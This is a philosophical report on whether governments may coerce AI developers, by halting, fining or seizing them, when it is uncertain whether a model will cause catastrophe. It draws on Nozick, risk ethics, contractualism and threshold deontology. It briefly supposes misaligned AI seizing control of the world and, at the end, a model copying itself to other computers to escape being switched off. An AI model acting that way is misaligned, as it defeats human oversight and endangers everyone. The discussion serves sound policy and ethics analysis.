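# Whether It Is Morally Permissible to Coerce AI Developers Under Uncertainty

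## What it means to coerce an AI developer

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence systems, from chatbots to agents that write software with little supervision. A government can force a developer to stop building a system, give up its computers or reveal what it knows, even before anyone is sure that the system is dangerous. Whether this is morally permissible is part of a much older disagreement about when a society may use force against someone who has harmed nobody yet and perhaps never will.

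Coercing AI developers became a practical matter in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its Claude models. In July, as Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. The law gives little guidance on when to use such a capacity. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping a system in only seven. The US Congress has passed no law that settles who may halt an AI system.

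In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model, until it performs well on the data and tasks its makers have chosen. Attempts to control AI development usually target computing power because the chips come from few suppliers, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. An outsider can therefore find, count and switch off the chips, which is much harder to do with ideas or code.

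### From a request to a seizure

In this report, to coerce someone is to use force or the threat of a penalty to make them act or refrain from acting. Persuading or paying a company is not coercion. Philosophers have defended both narrower and wider definitions, and the choice of definition affects the later argument, so it needs some defence.

The modern debate begins with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose a regulator announces a fine for training any model above a certain size. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes Nozick's account, the regulator coerces a company only if all of the following are true. The regulator aims to keep the company from training such a model. It tells the company that training one will bring a fine that makes training less attractive than not training. The company believes this and does not train the model, partly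 to make the fine less likely.

Nozick's account fits a fine that succeeds. But officers who walk into a data centre and unplug the machines have not coerced anyone in his sense, because they did not work through the company's choice. Nor has a regulator coerced a company that ignores the threat and trains anyway. Others define coercion more broadly. J. R. Lucas, writing three years before Nozick, treated imprisonment as the model case, and Scott Anderson has since argued that force and threats are two ways of enforcing a decision about what somebody else will do. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also recognises both physical coercion and coercion that works through the will. The broader definition suits AI developers better. A government that wants to stop a training run will probably issue an order, attach a penalty and keep the power to cut the electricity,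 and it would be strange if only the penalty raised a moral question.

Threats also differ from offers, because only a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than a baseline, the situation they would or should otherwise be in. Nozick saw that the baseline can be hard to determine. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to spare him tomorrow if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. Nozick chose the baseline that the slave himself would prefer.

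Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard starting point for later work, builds morality into the definition. On his account, a proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights, and gives him no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains why an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not seem to coerce anyone. But it creates a difficulty for a debate about AI. If a company ought to stop, an order to stop does not obviously leave it worse off than it ought to be, so the company's opponents could say that they are not coercing it and have nothing to justify. William Edmundson reached roughly that conclusion about just laws in general, though Wertheimer himself thought that coercion could be justified. A morally neutral definition avoids settling the question by choice of words. On such a definition,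 as Kiener notes, both the robber with a gun and the police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" are coercing someone, and one can then ask which of them is morally permitted to do so.

With this in hand, it is possible to put the things a government might do to a developer on a rough scale.

A request is the least coercive kind of pressure, because the company can refuse without consequence. Requests from a state are seldom so free of pressure. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 because the government asked, and Perez reports that it complied under protest, although the government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. A party whose power is well known can often get its way without making a threat, so it matters whether the company had reason to expect a penalty for refusing. Warnings are also at the least coercive level. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching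 notes on Nozick's essay, distinguishes them from threats using the example of an employer who announces that he will close the business if the staff vote for a union. He is warning them if he would close it anyway and only wants them to know, but threatening them if he has decided to close it partly to make voting for the union less attractive.

A government might also agree to buy a company's AI services only if the company lets inspectors test its models. This is normally an offer, because a company with no claim to the contract is no worse off without it. It comes closer to coercion if the government has closed off the company's alternatives. In David Zimmerman's example, an employer offers a stranded islander work for very low pay while preventing anyone on the island from building a boat. A government would be doing much the same if it kept a developer from buying chips anywhere else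 and then offered to sell it some on conditions.

A fine is a threat, though not always a serious one. A company that expects to earn billions from a model may treat a million-dollar fine as a price and pay it. Compelled disclosure is about as coercive. It requires a developer, under threat of penalties, to reveal test results, incidents, plans or details of its models, so the developer loses secrets but can keep its machines running.

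A halt is an order that a developer stop training or running a model, temporarily or permanently. The company cannot pay to continue, because the government intends to enforce the order regardless. Even if the company complies quietly, it is like the bar customer who walks out because the bouncer would otherwise carry her. The most severe measure is seizure, in which the government takes control of a developer's computers or models, with or without compensation, whatever the company chooses.

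The scale ranks measures by how little choice they leave the developer, not by how much damage they do. A ruinous fine can hurt a company far more than a week's halt, and shareholders might well prefer a seizure with full compensation to a year's halt with none.

### Wrong and regrettable

Probably the most common view among philosophers is that there is always a moral reason against coercion, but that other considerations can justify it. In Immanuel Kant's version, coercion hinders freedom, but a state may use it against someone who is hindering the freedom of others.

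This leaves room for two complaints about coercion. Coercion is wrong if, all things considered, one may not do it. It is regrettable if one may do it but it still takes from someone something they had a claim to keep. Much of the argument about AI developers is about which of these complaints they have, if either.

A constraint is a moral rule against treating people in a certain way, even when doing so would bring about more good. For example, a surgeon may not take a healthy person's spare kidney by force, even if another patient will die without it. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that the rule must not come from a special relationship, as a parent's duties do. They also report disagreement over how strong constraints are. Catholic moral theologians have traditionally treated the ban on deliberately killing the innocent as absolute. Others let constraints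 give way, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. Under this more flexible position, called threshold deontology, constraints hold until the harm to be prevented passes a certain size.

Someone is liable to a harm when, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to suffer it. If a man swings a bottle at a stranger and sprains his wrist when the stranger shoves him away, the stranger has not wronged him. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, including whether he must be to blame or need only have knowingly taken a risk.

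A lesser-evil justification permits infringing a right that someone still has, because doing so prevents a far greater harm. Firefighters may break through a neighbour's fence to reach a burning house, although the neighbour had nothing to do with the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains how this differs from liability afterwards. The man with the bottle cannot complain or ask for compensation, but the neighbour still has his right, so he can reasonably expect somebody to pay for the fence. Because the right survives, the harm prevented must also be much larger than the harm done. For an AI developer forced to halt, which justification applies could make a large financial difference.

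One limit on both kinds of justification is necessity, which requires that no less harmful means would achieve the aim about as well. A teacher who can separate two fighting pupils by stepping between them may not knock one of them down. "About as well" matters because the gentler option may be less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 90% chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm. Killing still seems necessary if breaking the arm has only a 10% chance of working, but perhaps not if it has a 70% chance.

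Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm prevented. A shopkeeper may grab a shoplifter's sleeve but may not shoot him over a chocolate bar, even if shooting is the only way to stop him. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on self-defence and war, splits this requirement in two. Narrow proportionality limits the harm one may do to people who are liable to some harm, while wide proportionality, which is much stricter, covers harm to everybody else. A halt could raise both issues, because it costs the developer money and delays whatever its customers, or hospital patients, would have gained from the model.

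### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

All the examples so far assume that people know what will happen. With AI they do not, so the question "may the government do this?" has more than one meaning.

The usual illustration is Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the cure relative to the facts, but drug A relative to her evidence, even though A is the one option that is certain not to be the best. We would blame her for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns illustrative values to the outcomes: 100 for a cure, 90 for relief and minus 100 for death. If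 B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 on average, against 90 for A.

Evidence-relative permissibility concerns what one may do given the available evidence, whatever the facts turn out to be. This sense matters most for officials, who have to decide before they know the facts. It leaves open whose evidence counts. A developer has usually seen test results that the government has not, so forcing the developer to disclose them can change what the government may do next.

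People can also be uncertain about what is morally right. This is called moral uncertainty, and no test result removes it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that will protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but not whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. The term also covers disagreement between people. Two officials could agree on every probability concerning an AI system and still disagree about whether to halt it.

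### The example run

A single fixed case helps keep these issues apart. Suppose a company is partway through training a model. On the best evidence, there is a 1% chance that the model will kill all 8 billion people alive. Otherwise it will bring large benefits, such as new medicines. Halting for one year would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.5% and cost the company $10 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them. Later sections vary them to see which arguments still hold.

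The halt has a 0.5 per cent chance of saving 8 billion people, so on average it saves 40 million lives. But there is a 99 per cent chance that the model would have done no harm, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it kills everyone despite the halt. A government that orders the halt will therefore almost certainly have stopped a company without preventing any deaths, and if it did prevent them, nobody may ever be able to show it. Its decision may still have been right relative to the evidence, even if it was wrong relative to the facts.

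The example does not specify whether the company has been careless, whether a gentler measure would also reduce the risk to 0.5%, or whether a rival would keep training in the meantime, all of which could matter a great deal.

### Four positions

People could accept every number in the example and still disagree about the halt. Most of the arguments support one of four positions, and some people hold more than one.

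- **Developers may be stopped because they impose risk without consent.** Eight billion people face a chance of death that they never agreed to, and on this view they have a complaint against the company now, whether or not the model ever harms them.
- **Developers may be stopped because the stakes override their rights.** The company may have behaved perfectly well and may keep every right it had. The government may infringe those rights anyway, as the firefighters may break the fence, and it may owe the company compensation.
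- **Developers may not be stopped, because of lost benefits and unproven harm.** The halt takes away a year of benefits that were very likely to arrive, and some of the people who needed the new medicines will die waiting. Against this stands a danger that nobody has demonstrated.
- **Developers may not be stopped, or only within strict limits, because of the power that enforcement creates.** An authority that can shut down any large computer on suspicion is dangerous too, and it could use that power for other ends. This is a worry from non-ideal theory, the part of political philosophy that asks what to do when people or institutions do not act justly.

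## The argument that developers impose risk without consent

If a company exposed a stranger to a 1% chance of death for profit, without asking her, most people would think she was entitled to have the company stopped. She would not have to show that stopping the company was best for society. She would have her own complaint against it, which would be just as strong if nobody else were in danger. The strongest rights-based case for coercing AI developers is that everyone alive has this same complaint against them.

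The argument has three premises. First, each person has a claim that others not put her at serious risk of death without her consent. Second, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, put everyone at such a risk. Third, people, or a government acting for them, may use force to uphold such claims. If all three are true, a government may halt the example run on behalf of any one of the 8 billion people it endangers.

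The example run assumes the second premise, which people dispute. Häggström (2025) defends it in two steps in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. The first is that developers can, perhaps soon, build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. The second is that unless developers make the machine's goals match human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense.

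Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also illustrates the first premise with an example. A taxi reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5, and finds three differences that he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model causes catastrophe, 8 billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver at least asks. The last two do give Altman more reason for restraint, but the first is less clear, because an unknown probability might be far below 1% as well as far above it. The passengers also lose very little by refusing, whereas Nick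 Bostrom has compared advanced AI to risky surgery on patients who will die without it. Someone on the way to such an operation might well tell the driver to jump.

### Why Nozick neither permits nor forbids every risk

Anyone who argues from rights has to say how much risk violates a right. Nozick, whose account of coercion began the modern debate, addressed this question in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He was deeply suspicious of state power, so any risks he would let people forbid are a good test of what a rights theory allows.

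Suppose first that people could do anything to one another as long as they paid compensation afterwards. A man who slips, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 may seem lucky. But if a stranger announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. So will people whose arms he never breaks, and nobody compensates them for their fear. Payment afterwards also lets the injurer pay the least his victim would have accepted, when the victim might have negotiated a share of the gains beforehand. And some injuries cannot be compensated, or cost more than the injurer has.

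Nozick also rejects a ban on every risky activity to which the possible victims have not agreed. Under such a ban, people would live in fear of being punished for accidents. Often nobody can identify the victims beforehand, or can do so only at enormous cost. The ban would also sacrifice activities as useful as mining and running trains.

A compromise would be to say that an action violates someone's rights if its expected harm to her, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed amount. Nozick saw that his own tradition could not accept this, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has the same expected harm as losing a penny.

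That left Nozick with three policies towards a risky action. A society can forbid the action and punish it even when it hurts nobody. It can permit the action on condition that whoever does it compensates the people they hurt. Or it can require them to compensate everyone they put at risk, hurt or not. He thought that compensating everyone at risk would be fairer than letting people impose ordinary risks on each other, but too cumbersome to work.

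Risks of death are the hardest case for him, because the dead cannot be compensated. He suggests that a person could sell, while alive, the right to whatever compensation her estate would receive if somebody killed her. This might work for train crashes, but it would not work for the example run, because the catastrophe would also kill the buyer, the company's staff and the judges. Compensating only the victims is therefore impossible, so the remaining options are to forbid the run or to pay everyone in advance.

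### What a halted company could claim

Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example is a man with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and now he has to pay for taxis. According to Nozick's principle of compensation, those who gain security from the ban may impose it only if they make up for the disadvantage it causes him.

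The principle does not require compensation for everyone who loses from a ban. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. Nor do a factory's neighbours owe its owner anything for preventing him from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Nozick first tried to explain the difference by saying that almost everyone drives, while few people play Russian roulette or run such factories. But he noticed that one can also describe the factory owner as earning a living, which almost everyone does. His better explanation compares a person's situation under the ban with the normal one. The factory owner has lost his most profitable option but still has other profitable ones, so the ban leaves him no worse placed than most people.

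A halted AI company looks much more like the factory owner than the epileptic. In the example run it loses $10 billion, but it can still sell its existing models and train safer ones, so on Nozick's principle the public probably owes it nothing. A start-up with only one product might have a better claim to compensation, and so might a company that the government halted while letting its rivals take the same risk. Even then, Nozick would require payment only for the disadvantage, not the whole loss. If the 8 billion people whom the halt protects had to cover the full $10 billion, each would pay $1.25.

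Some libertarians think that Nozick conceded far too much. The economist Murray Rothbard replied in 1977 that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, renews the objection, pointing out that Nozick would let people forbid procedures merely because they know too little about them. Much of the worry about AI rests on the same lack of knowledge. Warren would permit force only against someone who has begun an aggressive action, such as an armed robber entering a house. He would not permit it against a group of known robbers meeting for pizza, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely.

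It is hard to say which of these a training run resembles. The company is not attacking anyone, but Warren admits that his test does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, and a training run has more in common with those than with the pizza example. He also thinks it is permissible to kill a mad scientist to save the world. So even on his strict view, whether coercing a developer is permissible depends largely on how near and likely the catastrophe is.

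### Paying for the risk in advance

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described a form of advance payment he called "apocalypse insurance". He wanted to show that even a strict libertarian can object to what AI companies are doing. He argues that a factory owner who fills the air with lead dust should pay for the damage, and should have to buy insurance if he might cause more damage than he can pay for. Without insurance, the owner keeps the profits when things go well and others bear the loss when they do not, which Soares regards as a kind of theft.

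Ordinary insurance does not help with extinction, because an insurer would know it would never have to pay and would sell the policy for almost nothing. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that developers should pay for the harm they cause even when they have been careful. Nobody can sue over human extinction, so he proposes extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This works only if such accidents are common. He estimates that if there were 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there were only ten, developers would probably still have too little reason to prevent the worst harms.

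Soares proposes that an AI company must pay people before it puts them at risk. Airlines slightly endanger people on the ground, and in principle each of those people could ask for a tiny payment. In the same way, an AI company would have to offer each person enough money that she would prefer taking both the money and the risk to having neither. If the company could not afford this, it would have to stop.

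Suppose that a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The example run's 1% chance of death then comes to 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, which is more than six times what the world economy produces in a year. After a one-year halt, the risk is 0.5% and the total is $400 trillion. No company could pay either amount, so on these numbers requiring apocalypse insurance would amount to a ban.

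The numbers depend on several assumptions. The $10 million comes from what people accept for much smaller risks, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident at work. Many would want far more than 100 times as much for a 1% chance of death, and some would refuse any price, which would rule out consent if everyone has to agree. The calculation gives every life the same value, though a poor person might settle for less than a rich one, and it leaves out future generations. It also assumes that someone can establish that the risk is 1%.

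Above all, it counts the risk and leaves out the benefits. A patient who expects the new medicines to save her might accept the risk without compensation. If the model's benefits were worth more than $100,000 to each person, nobody's prospects would be worse on balance. Even then, the company would have made the trade without asking, on terms it chose. It is also unclear whether a promise of future benefits should count as compensation. One critic of the proposal noted that a company could offer the public another 1% of the vast wealth it hopes to create, which might cover the amount owed on paper but would leave everyone in just as much danger.

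Soares did not expect anyone to set up such a scheme. He would have liked people to enforce it without violence, by refusing to trade with companies that did not pay. Since no such scheme exists, he turns to a state-enforced shutdown as a last resort.

One commenter on the proposal doubted that the strictest libertarians would accept even its premise that the risk violates people's rights. The commenter cited Rothbard's *The Ethics of Liberty*, which allows force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". Rothbard warned that allowing force against vague future threats could excuse any tyranny. The danger from an unfinished AI model looks like a vague future threat. The commenter added that Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, does not think that aeroplanes or nuclear power stations violate the rights of people who live near them.

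But if a danger arrives all at once, people who wait for it to become immediate, as this test requires, may never get to act. Suppose, as another commenter suggested, that a man builds a nuclear reactor at home. He wishes nobody any harm and is far too confident in his own skill. On Rothbard's test he threatens no one until something visibly goes wrong, and by then his neighbours may be unable to stop it. Rothbard could still be right that governments would abuse a power to stop risky projects, but that is a reason to distrust governments, and the neighbours still have a complaint against the man.

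### Consent from 8 billion people

Häggström thinks some risks are too small for people to forbid. He would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since he is more likely than that to start a global disaster by crossing the street. But he already finds a one-in-a-million chance troubling. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He does not treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

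The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not name a figure for himself, but he believes that the actual risk is well into double digits and that developers should have to show otherwise before they release a model. He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At 1%, the risk in the example run, it would take 69 releases.

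Somebody has to choose the limit, whatever it is. A doctor needs a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to large engineering projects. If each person could refuse, a single objector could stop anything that affects everyone, and much of the technology that made people richer would never have existed. But it would be wrong to speak of informed consent if people could not refuse. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks developers need this consent even if their models prove safe, because they expect to transform work and most of the rest of society.

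This demand is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If each person has a claim not to be put at risk, her neighbours cannot waive it by outvoting her, just as three people in the taxi cannot consent on behalf of the fourth. If a vote can settle the matter, each person has only a claim to a say, and a government could no longer halt the run on this ground once voters had approved it. It is also unclear who should vote. An American election would exclude people in India and Nigeria, who would also die if the run went wrong.

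### If this risk, why not driving?

Steigleder notes in *Risk and Rights* that a right not to be harmed seems at first to imply a right not to be put at risk. But almost everything people do puts others at risk. Each car on the road makes it slightly more likely that a pedestrian will die, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent. If people were entitled to block every risk they hadn't agreed to, they could block driving, flying and most of modern life. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

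*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions to the problem of paralysis. One counts a risk as a violation only if it exceeds some threshold. The other lets people infringe the right if they pay compensation. The paper finds practical difficulties with both and concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

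The exact threshold may not matter for the example run, because one can be unsure where it is and still be confident that the run exceeds it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that it is hard to find any above one in 10,000. The run's 1% risk is a hundred times higher than one in 10,000. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, or about 0.015% of the world's population, so the run is about as dangerous to the average person as 65 years of road traffic. The exact threshold would matter to a government faced with a model whose chance of causing catastrophe was one in 50,000, because that falls within the range of proposals.

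A text from Stockholm University recounts a related worry raised by the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. A theory of individual rights seems to recommend spreading danger so thinly that no one faces enough of it to complain, even if it kills many people in total. This worry does not apply to the example run, because the risk is large for each person as well as for humanity.

Hansson does not think a threshold can solve the problem, for the reason Nozick gave about the penny. He assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to society is not enough, because it would allow a factory to poison its neighbours for the profit of people far away. But requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because it would rule out driving, which puts strangers at risk without benefiting them.

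Hansson argues that people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair exchange. People put up with danger from other people's cars because they can drive too. The risks exchanged need not be the same. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near the factory that makes the things she uses. Hansson requires the exchange to be fair because a system could make the rich much better off while leaving the workers who face most of the danger barely better off than they would be outside society. His final rule permits putting a person at risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage."

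Driving probably passes this test. The example run is less likely to, because a few companies can endanger a farmer in Malawi who cannot endanger them in return and has no assurance of benefiting. The run might still be worth the risk to him if cheap new medicines cut his chance of an early death by more than one percentage point. So Hansson's rule supports stopping the company until the benefits are likely to reach the people who bear the risk, but gives much less support to stopping it permanently.

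It also matters what one counts as the system. The run may offer the farmer little on its own, but it is also part of modern technology, which has already done him a great deal of good through vaccines and mobile phones. The company will prefer to count all of modern technology as the system, and Hansson's rule does not determine which description is right.

### Each person's prospects and each person's fate

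T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another attempt to justify risks to each person separately. On this theory, an action is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People's objections are compared individually, so many small objections cannot be added together to defeat a large one.

In an example from Hansson, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only repairman who can repair the leak would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, but the repairman's objection is far stronger than any single neighbour's. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

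Contractualists disagree about how to measure objections when the outcome is uncertain. On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's objection depends on her prospects beforehand. Johann Frick defends a version of this view, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that he has in mind large-scale, one-off risks. An AI training run would impose a risk of that kind. One of Frick's examples is mass vaccination. If a vaccine gives every child a much better chance of surviving, it can be justified to each of them in advance, although it will fail to save a few. On the *ex post* view, the strength of the objection depends on what actually happens to the person. A child who dies has an objection to her death, and the fact that she was unlikely to die does not weaken it. Suikkanen attributes this view to Scanlon in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*.

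Suikkanen objects that the ex ante view gives moral importance to whether anyone knows who the victims will be. The ex post view seems to prohibit useful activities that are bound to kill somebody. If an aeroplane will eventually crash into someone's house and kill her, her objection to flying is stronger than any traveller's objection to taking the train instead, so flying seems wrong. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view but accepts that it seems to rule out many valuable activities.

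The two views do not both support halting the example run, because many people stand to gain from it. Both would support halting it if the only stakes were the 1% chance of death that everyone faces and the money the company would lose.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the ex ante view as favouring whoever has the strongest individual claim. For a healthy 30-year-old, the halt removes half a percentage point of risk and delays medicines that she probably does not need yet. But a patient whose chance of survival would rise by ten percentage points if the medicines came a year sooner would lose those ten points under the halt and gain back half a point. Her claim against the halt is nearly 20 times as strong as the 30-year-old's claim for it, so even one such patient would seem to rule out the halt.

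The ex post view is no more helpful. If the government halts the run, somebody will almost certainly die waiting for a medicine. If the run continues, there is a 99% chance that it kills nobody, in which case nobody has an objection. So the ex post view might permit a gamble with everyone's life, even though it seems to forbid flying. One could reply that possible deaths count in full, however unlikely. People on both sides could then object that they would die, and Scanlon lets numbers decide between equally strong objections, which would favour the halt.

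*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a third view, on which objective chance weakens an objection but ignorance does not. Whether a half-trained AI model will turn out to be deadly may already depend mostly on facts about it that nobody knows how to check. If so, the 1% mainly reflects ignorance, and the objection of the people whom the model would kill keeps almost all its force.

Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, adds that people differ in how much risk they are willing to take, so a cautious person could reasonably reject a limit that a bolder one would accept. Nobody can avoid the risk from the example run by moving, as people sometimes can with cars or factories.

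Someone who favours the halt has a better reply to the patient. She would die of her illness if the medicine came too late, whereas the 30-year-old, if killed by the model, would die because of what a company did. Most people who believe in rights think that killing is worse than failing to save, and the patient has no right to a medicine that does not exist yet. The rights-based case for coercion depends heavily on the distinction between killing and failing to save. But the distinction does not fully answer the patient, because the government would be stopping a company that is willing to make the medicine, and preventing someone from helping a dying woman is harder to defend than not helping her oneself.

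## The argument that the stakes override developers' rights

The rights-based case for halting the example run depends on a complaint against the company, but a lesser-evil justification does not. A government may override the company's rights to prevent a far greater harm, even if the company has wronged nobody.

Anyone who argues that the stakes override developers' rights can set aside the puzzles about consent and fair exchange, but must explain how much harm is enough to override a right.

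### How much harm is enough

Very few philosophers think that every right holds whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which the possibility of human extinction makes unusually literal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of an absolute ban on torturing an innocent person, even to find a hidden nuclear bomb. Someone could accept that ban and still think the state may switch off a developer's computer.

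The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended threshold deontology in a 1989 article about torture. As Alexander (2000) explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but may, and perhaps must, do so if enough lives are in danger. Moore compares a constraint to a dam. The water behind it rises with every life at stake but spills over only when it reaches the top.

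Moore thinks preventing horrors matters more than making comfortable people more comfortable. So a company could not easily use his argument to justify forcing families off their land for a data centre on the grounds that its model would make everybody richer.

Shelly Kagan, who does not believe in constraints himself, calls this position moderate deontology and distinguishes several forms of it. The threshold might be a fixed number of lives, or it might slide, so that a worse wrong needs a greater justification. Samantha Brennan, who favours a sliding threshold, points out that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing him.

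A halt is closer in seriousness to the punch than to killing someone. Suppose that saving 1,000 lives would justify killing an innocent person. Most people would say that costing a company's many shareholders $10 billion is a smaller wrong than killing one of them. If smaller wrongs take fewer lives saved to justify, then saving fewer than 1,000 should be enough to justify the halt, which saves 40 million on average.

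In the torture example the bomb will certainly go off, whereas the halt has a 99.5% chance of saving nobody, a difference that the average obscures. Philosophers have proposed formal rules for combining probabilities with constraints, but they disagree about whether a small chance of an enormous harm reaches the threshold.

### Alexander's objection

Larry Alexander asks why the threshold should be in one place rather than another. If one may torture an innocent person to save 1,000 people, why not to save 900? Or why not require 2,000?

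He also shows that a threshold has strange results in cases just below it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and only 999 people are in danger. Somebody could drag one more person into danger and then kill an innocent person to save them all. It seems absurd that endangering someone could make a killing permissible.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose officials may halt a training run only if it carries at least a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a company's current run carries a 0.9% risk. An official who wants to stop it could approve the company's request for more chips, wait until the risk reaches 1%, and then order the halt. The company could also exploit the rule by splitting one dangerous project into several runs that each stay below 1%.

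Moore has compared the worry about arbitrariness to the puzzle of how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the number, but heaps exist and a single stone is not one. This seems right. Laws set a voting age although nobody thinks people acquire good judgment on that exact day, and a regulator could set a limit on risk in the same spirit. But Alexander has a more basic objection to thresholds. He suspects that deontologists added them only to escape embarrassing counterexamples, and that nothing in their theory explains them. Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) responds to this charge, and whether it succeeds depends on how one understands deontological constraints. Weightier reasons can defeat a constraint if it is just a very weighty reason itself, but if it is supposed to exclude consequences from consideration, it is hard to see why they should start to count at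 1,000 lives.

Treating constraints as weighty reasons also makes the threshold less abrupt. Just below it, the case for acting is almost as strong as the case against, so a small mistake about where the threshold falls is not disastrous. The encyclopedia warns that a sliding threshold may then amount to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own wrongdoing. That would trouble someone who wanted to keep deontology separate from consequentialism, but it should trouble a government much less, since under either theory it would need a strong reason to infringe rights.

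A deontologist could answer the case of the extra victim by saying that people must not rely on an emergency they deliberately created. This would stop the official who approves the extra chips, but perhaps not one who just waits for the risk to grow.

The more serious difficulty for the example run is what a government may do once the stakes pass the threshold. Deontologists have not settled whether people should then do whatever saves the most lives. If they should, a government that may halt the run may also imprison the engineers, as long as that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. A sliding threshold avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each measure. A risk large enough to justify a halt may be too small to justify seizing the company, and far too small to justify imprisoning anyone.

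### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer asked how far these exceptions can go. His main case is the British bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians. Walzer thinks a state may do such a thing only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill.

Walzer thinks leaders may override the rights of the innocent only when a danger is both imminent and extreme, such as the destruction or enslavement of a people. He regarded a Nazi victory as a threat to everything decent in human life. Britain may have met both conditions after France fell in 1940, when it was fighting alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. But the bombing continued for years after the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war, and most of the civilians it killed died in that later period. Walzer condemns those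 later attacks. He also thinks that leaders who override the rights of the innocent in a real emergency are still guilty of wrongdoing.

The death of everyone on Earth is as extreme as a danger can be. It is harder to say whether the danger from an AI model is imminent, since the model in the example run might do nothing harmful for years after its training ends. But imminence probably matters because it removes the chance to use gentler measures later. A government ought to wait if it could get better tests and still switch the model off. But if the model might copy itself to other computers as soon as it was capable enough, the last safe moment to stop it could come while the danger still looked remote.

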